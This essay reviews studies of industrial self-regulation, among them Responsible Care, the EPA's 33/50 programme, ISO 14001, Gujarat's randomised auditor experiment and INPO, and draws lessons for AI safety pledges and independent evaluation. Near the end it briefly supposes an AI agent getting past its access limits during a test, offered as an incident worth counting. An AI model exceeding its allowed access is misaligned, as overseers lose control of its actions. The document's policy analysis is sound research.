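Responsible Care may have done better on accidents. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) discusses an earlier study in which members had fewer accidents than non-members between 1988 and 2001. The estimated benefit was 2.99 or 0.66 fewer accidents a year per 100 plants, depending on the method used to allow for self-selection. Li and colleagues applied a similar method to 1995–2010 and found no significant benefit. The programme may have helped early on, or other companies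 may have caught up.

The results may differ because a company has its own reasons to prevent an explosion, which can destroy its plant and kill its staff, while much of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people. This is a reason not to judge a whole programme by the promises its members have an interest in keeping.

Li and colleagues also describe a test of whether members complied with the programme's requirement to make their safety and environmental policies public. In 1992 a campaign group telephoned 192 member plants and asked nine questions about these policies. Only 58% responded, and 17% of those answered every question, or about one in ten of the plants called. When the group repeated the exercise in 1998, a quarter of the plants were willing and able to provide the required information.

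### Adding auditors to Responsible Care

The association announced in 2002 that members would need certificates from independent, accredited auditors. The scheme started in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete their first audits. They have to renew their certificates every three years. According to a federal report that King cites in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, his research with Lenox played a direct role in helping the programme achieve its promise.

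The audits don't seem to have reduced pollution or accidents. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, studied emissions at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. They measured how much members' emissions changed after certification became mandatory and subtracted the change at other chemical plants over the same years. They found no discernible effect on average. Using the same approach on 1,136 plants, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents.

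These results could miss a small benefit. In an earlier draft, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) counted every member plant as certified from 2005, though some may not have been audited until 2007, which would make any effect look smaller. Also, by 2002 government rules covered 75% of the activities in the original Responsible Care, compared with 13% in 1988, so non-members had to do most of the same things.

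A better explanation is probably that the auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting environmental goals and following them up. The certificate doesn't require a particular level of emissions, so a company could pass while emitting as much as before. Similarly, a firm with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can still sell a biased hiring tool.

### The 33/50 programme

In 1991 the EPA asked companies to help cut national releases and transfers of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. About 1,300 companies agreed, and they accounted for over 60% of the 1988 emissions of these chemicals. The agency set no targets for individual companies and no penalties for refusing or dropping out. It published participants' names and gave participants certificates.

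The EPA reported that the country reached the 50% target in 1994, a year early. But the agency measured progress from 1988, three years before the programme existed, and the total included reductions by companies that hadn't joined.

Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, tried to separate the programme's effect from the overall trend in emissions. They studied 2,034 facilities owned by 197 participating companies, comparing facilities that had made their own commitment to the EPA with those that hadn't. Emissions of the 17 chemicals fell between 1991 and 1995, but committing to the programme made no measurable difference.

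This comparison is a weak test of the whole programme because the facilities that made no commitment of their own still belonged to companies that had promised to reduce emissions. If a company ordered reductions at all its sites, both groups would improve equally and the programme would appear to have done nothing. The study is better evidence of whether a facility's own promise adds anything to its parent company's.

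Bi and Khanna (2012), in *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, also used facilities' own commitments, but found that participants reduced their releases significantly faster than non-participants. According to Vidovic and Khanna, an earlier version of this study included facilities whose parent companies had never joined. Those facilities make a cleaner comparison group, but their parent companies may have differed from the joiners in other ways. The effect was also weaker when Bi and Khanna used companies' commitments instead of facilities'.

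The results also depend on how emissions are measured. Li and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Gamper-Rabindran that weighted emissions by their danger to health and found no reduction attributable to the programme in several key industries. A facility that replaces 1,000 pounds of a mild chemical with 500 pounds of a much more toxic one has halved its emissions by weight but may have increased the risk to its neighbours' health.

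Researchers also disagree about how to allow for the general decline in pollution, which they could easily mistake for an effect of the programme.

Innes and Sam (2008) found that participants in the programme received less scrutiny from regulators, that the prospect of this encouraged firms to join, and that pollution fell in return. If they are right, a formally voluntary programme worked partly because the EPA could also inspect and penalise the same companies. An AI summit pledge offers no such reward unless the government behind it also regulates the signatories.

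### ISO 14001

The environmental management standard ISO 14001 has had outside audits from the start, and its results are more encouraging. Potoski and Prakash's theory of clubs left open whether those audits were enough, and they tested this on more than 3,700 American facilities. Certified facilities complied better with government regulations than uncertified ones, after accounting for which facilities chose to be certified.

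In their 2013 draft, Vidovic and colleagues review the research on emissions and consider Potoski and Prakash (2005) and Toffel (2006) the most systematic studies, because both compared adopters with non-adopters over time. Using different methods, both studies found that certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones. Russo (2009) found that early adopters had lower emissions and that emissions kept falling the longer a facility was certified.

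By contrast, a 2005 study by King and colleagues found that certification showed outsiders that a company was working on its management system, but was not associated with lower emissions. Decoupling would produce this pattern, but the finding doesn't prove that companies sought certificates for show. A company might sincerely improve a plant's records and training without reducing the plant's emissions.

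Several older studies with favorable results deserve less weight. Some relied on questionnaires probably filled in by the managers who had decided to seek certification. Another surveyed only certified firms, so it had no comparison group. The Future of Life Institute's survey of AI companies has the same problem as the questionnaires wherever nobody outside the company can check the answers.

Audits seem to help under ISO 14001 but not under Responsible Care, which is odd because the association modelled Responsible Care's certification scheme on ISO 14001. One possible reason is that ISO 14001 plants chose to be audited. Managers who were about to invest in cleaner equipment may have sought a certificate at the same time, and statistical adjustments can't fully correct for plans that researchers don't observe. Responsible Care required certificates from all its members, including the reluctant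 ones. If this explanation is right, the Responsible Care result is the better guide to the effect of a pledge that required every AI signatory to get a management certificate.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The strongest evidence on auditors comes from a randomised experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). Gujarat already required many industrial plants to have their pollution audited every year, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

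The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group kept the existing system. In the other, the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and had independent technicians repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit, although the true figure was usually higher. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit. The plants they audited then reduced their pollution, although the legal limits were the same for both groups.

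The researchers chose at random which plants got the new system, so the experiment avoids the main doubt about the studies of Responsible Care and ISO 14001, that careful companies may have chosen to join. It can't show which change mattered most, since the researchers introduced random assignment of auditors, central payment and repeat measurements together. Gujarat's regulator could also punish plants that broke the limits, so an honest report had consequences. The same audits might have had less effect on the plants if the limits had been voluntary.

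The companies that signed the White House accord choose and pay their own auditors, as plants did under Gujarat's old system. These auditors therefore have a similar reason to please their clients, though that doesn't mean they are dishonest.

### Programmes with a regulator behind them

Some American companies check their own compliance with pollution law and report violations to the EPA in return for lower penalties. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, used data from 1993 to 2003 on facilities covered by the Clean Air Act to study when companies kept their promises to police themselves. Companies were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. Those with poor compliance records were less likely to follow through.

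They also found that companies kept their commitments better under close supervision, and when they had made them without an explicit threat of sanctions. But regulators don't inspect at random, and if they concentrate on particular kinds of company, some of the difference may come from the companies rather than the inspections.

The best-known success of self-regulation is in American nuclear power, where operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. According to King and Lenox, the political scientist Joseph Rees judged INPO highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. INPO evaluates its members' plants with the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that INPO had twice shown the Commission its own assessment of a member, and that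 in one case the Commission inspected the plant and ordered it to shut down.

Rees's evidence is a detailed history without a comparison group. Every operator was subject to the same institute and regulator, so nobody can say how safe the plants would have been with the regulator alone. Public fear after Three Mile Island and the operators' growing experience may also have made the plants safer. The case does show how a self-regulatory body can use a government's power.

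The European Union's Code of Practice on Disinformation has moved towards this arrangement. Facebook, Google, Twitter and others adopted it as a voluntary text in 2018. A more detailed version followed in 2022, and Twitter left in 2023. On 1 July 2025 the code became a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act, so the independent audits that the Act requires of very large platforms now cover their commitments under the code. Companies can still decline commitments, as Google did shortly before the change when it refused to add fact-checks to its search results and YouTube videos.

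The disinformation code is the closest precedent for the EU's AI code, but it provides little evidence of effect because the largest platforms signed at about the same time and nobody has a reliable count of the disinformation on each platform before and after. It does show that lawmakers can attach audits to a voluntary text without rewriting it from scratch.

### The results against the theories

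The table sorts the programmes by who checked the participants and what could happen to those that fell short.

| Programme | Outside check | Possible consequence | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, to 2001 | None required | Expulsion, never used | No cut in pollution; fewer accidents in the early years |
| Responsible Care, from 2005 | Audits of management systems | Loss of membership | No discernible further improvement |
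| 33/50 | Public emissions reports required by law | None in the programme | Disputed |
| ISO 14001 | Audits of management systems | Loss of the certificate | Mostly favourable, but some contrary |
| Gujarat's reformed audits | Randomly assigned auditors and repeat measurements | Action by the state regulator | Honest reports and lower pollution |
| INPO | Evaluations by the institute | Action by the federal regulator | Judged successful, without a comparison group |

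Lenox expected firms with poor records to be the most eager to join programmes without checks, and the chemical studies support him. Dirtier facilities were also more likely to commit to 33/50, though they may have just had more pollution to cut. Marchant holds the opposite view, that careful firms join first, and this seems to fit the first White House signatories better. Researchers who study AI pledges therefore can't assume that the bias they have to correct runs in the same direction as it did for chemicals.

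The results also complicate the idea that a company keeps a promise if the chance of getting caught is high enough. Pollution at Responsible Care plants didn't measurably change after auditors arrived. The idea can still hold if the chance of getting caught is considered separately for each kind of failing. An auditor who reads a plant's procedures raises the chance of catching a missing procedure, but does little to catch excess emissions. The auditors in Gujarat, by contrast, measured the pollution itself.

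Responsible Care was a good test of the sociologists' view that shaming and shared norms can work without penalties, because the association relied on both and held thousands of meetings a year. Over more than a decade, pollution at members' plants didn't improve relative to other plants. The best evidence for the sociologists' view is the early reduction in accidents, which companies already wanted to avoid.

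The threat of government action does better. It appears in the studies of self-policing, in the case of INPO, and in Innes and Sam's account of 33/50. Short and Toffel's finding about explicit threats corrects the economic models, in which a stronger threat generally produces more effort.

### How far the results apply to AI

The number of companies is the most obvious difference. King and Lenox studied about 1,500 firms, while 20 companies signed the Seoul commitments. Suppose ten AI companies sign a new pledge and ten don't, and a year later eight signers and five non-signers have published safety tests. If those 13 would have published whether or not they signed, chance alone would still produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about one time in three. With 100 companies in each group and the same percentages, chance would produce such a gap less than once in 10,000 times.

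There may be fewer than ten suitable non-signers for comparison, as with the White House commitments. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note the same difficulty in other concentrated industries, where nearly all firms usually join a programme at the same time.

Self-regulation is easier in a small industry because companies can watch one another more easily and each has more to lose from a scandal that damages them all. INPO benefited from this. But nuclear regulation also reduced competition between operators, so a utility that spent an extra month on repairs was unlikely to lose customers to a faster rival. AI developers have no such protection. The nuclear comparison therefore supports an AI institute backed by a strong regulator more strongly than an institute working alone.

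The speed of change in AI is another obstacle. The chemical studies needed about a decade or more of data. King and Lenox kept their measure consistent by using only the 246 chemicals that plants had reported throughout the period. An AI company can replace its models, tests and safety policy within a year. A rising score may then reflect a better model, an easier test or a rewritten promise.

Measuring the harm is harder still. Experts disagree even about how to compare the toxicity of different chemicals. King and Lenox checked their toxicity weights against a system from Purdue University and found a correlation of only 0.13, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Their conclusions were the same with either system because both started from reported pounds of known substances. AI harms have no common unit like the pound, so researchers can't add a model's help with a cyberattack to a biased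 hiring decision and get a total for the company.

Catastrophes are too rare to be used to measure a pledge's effect. King and Lenox left chemical accidents out of their study for this reason. It would help to count less serious events, such as an agent getting past its access limits during a test. Developers would need a common definition and a legal duty to report, and the reports would have to start before the pledge under study. Voluntary reporting would be a poor substitute. Vidovic and Khanna cite research by Kim and Lyon showing that companies' voluntary reports of greenhouse gas reductions to the American government were biased in the companies' favour.

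The Gujarat result probably transfers best to AI, because it concerns auditors' incentives rather than anything peculiar to pollution. Governments or companies could also test it. Suppose six developers each commission 50 safety tests a year. A common fund could pay for evaluators and assign them at random to half of the 300 tests, while the developers chose and paid evaluators for the rest. A separate team would then repeat a sample from each half without knowing who had paid for the original tests.

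Randomising tests instead of companies would get around the shortage of companies, but tests at the same developer would have a lot in common, so 300 of them would provide less evidence than 300 independent cases. Repeating a test is also harder than measuring smoke again, because a model can answer differently each time and a skilled tester may find an ability that another misses. The separate team would need the same model version, access and amount of time. The experiment could show whether evaluators are more lenient with developers who hire them, but researchers would have to follow what developers did next to find out whether honest reports make them more careful.
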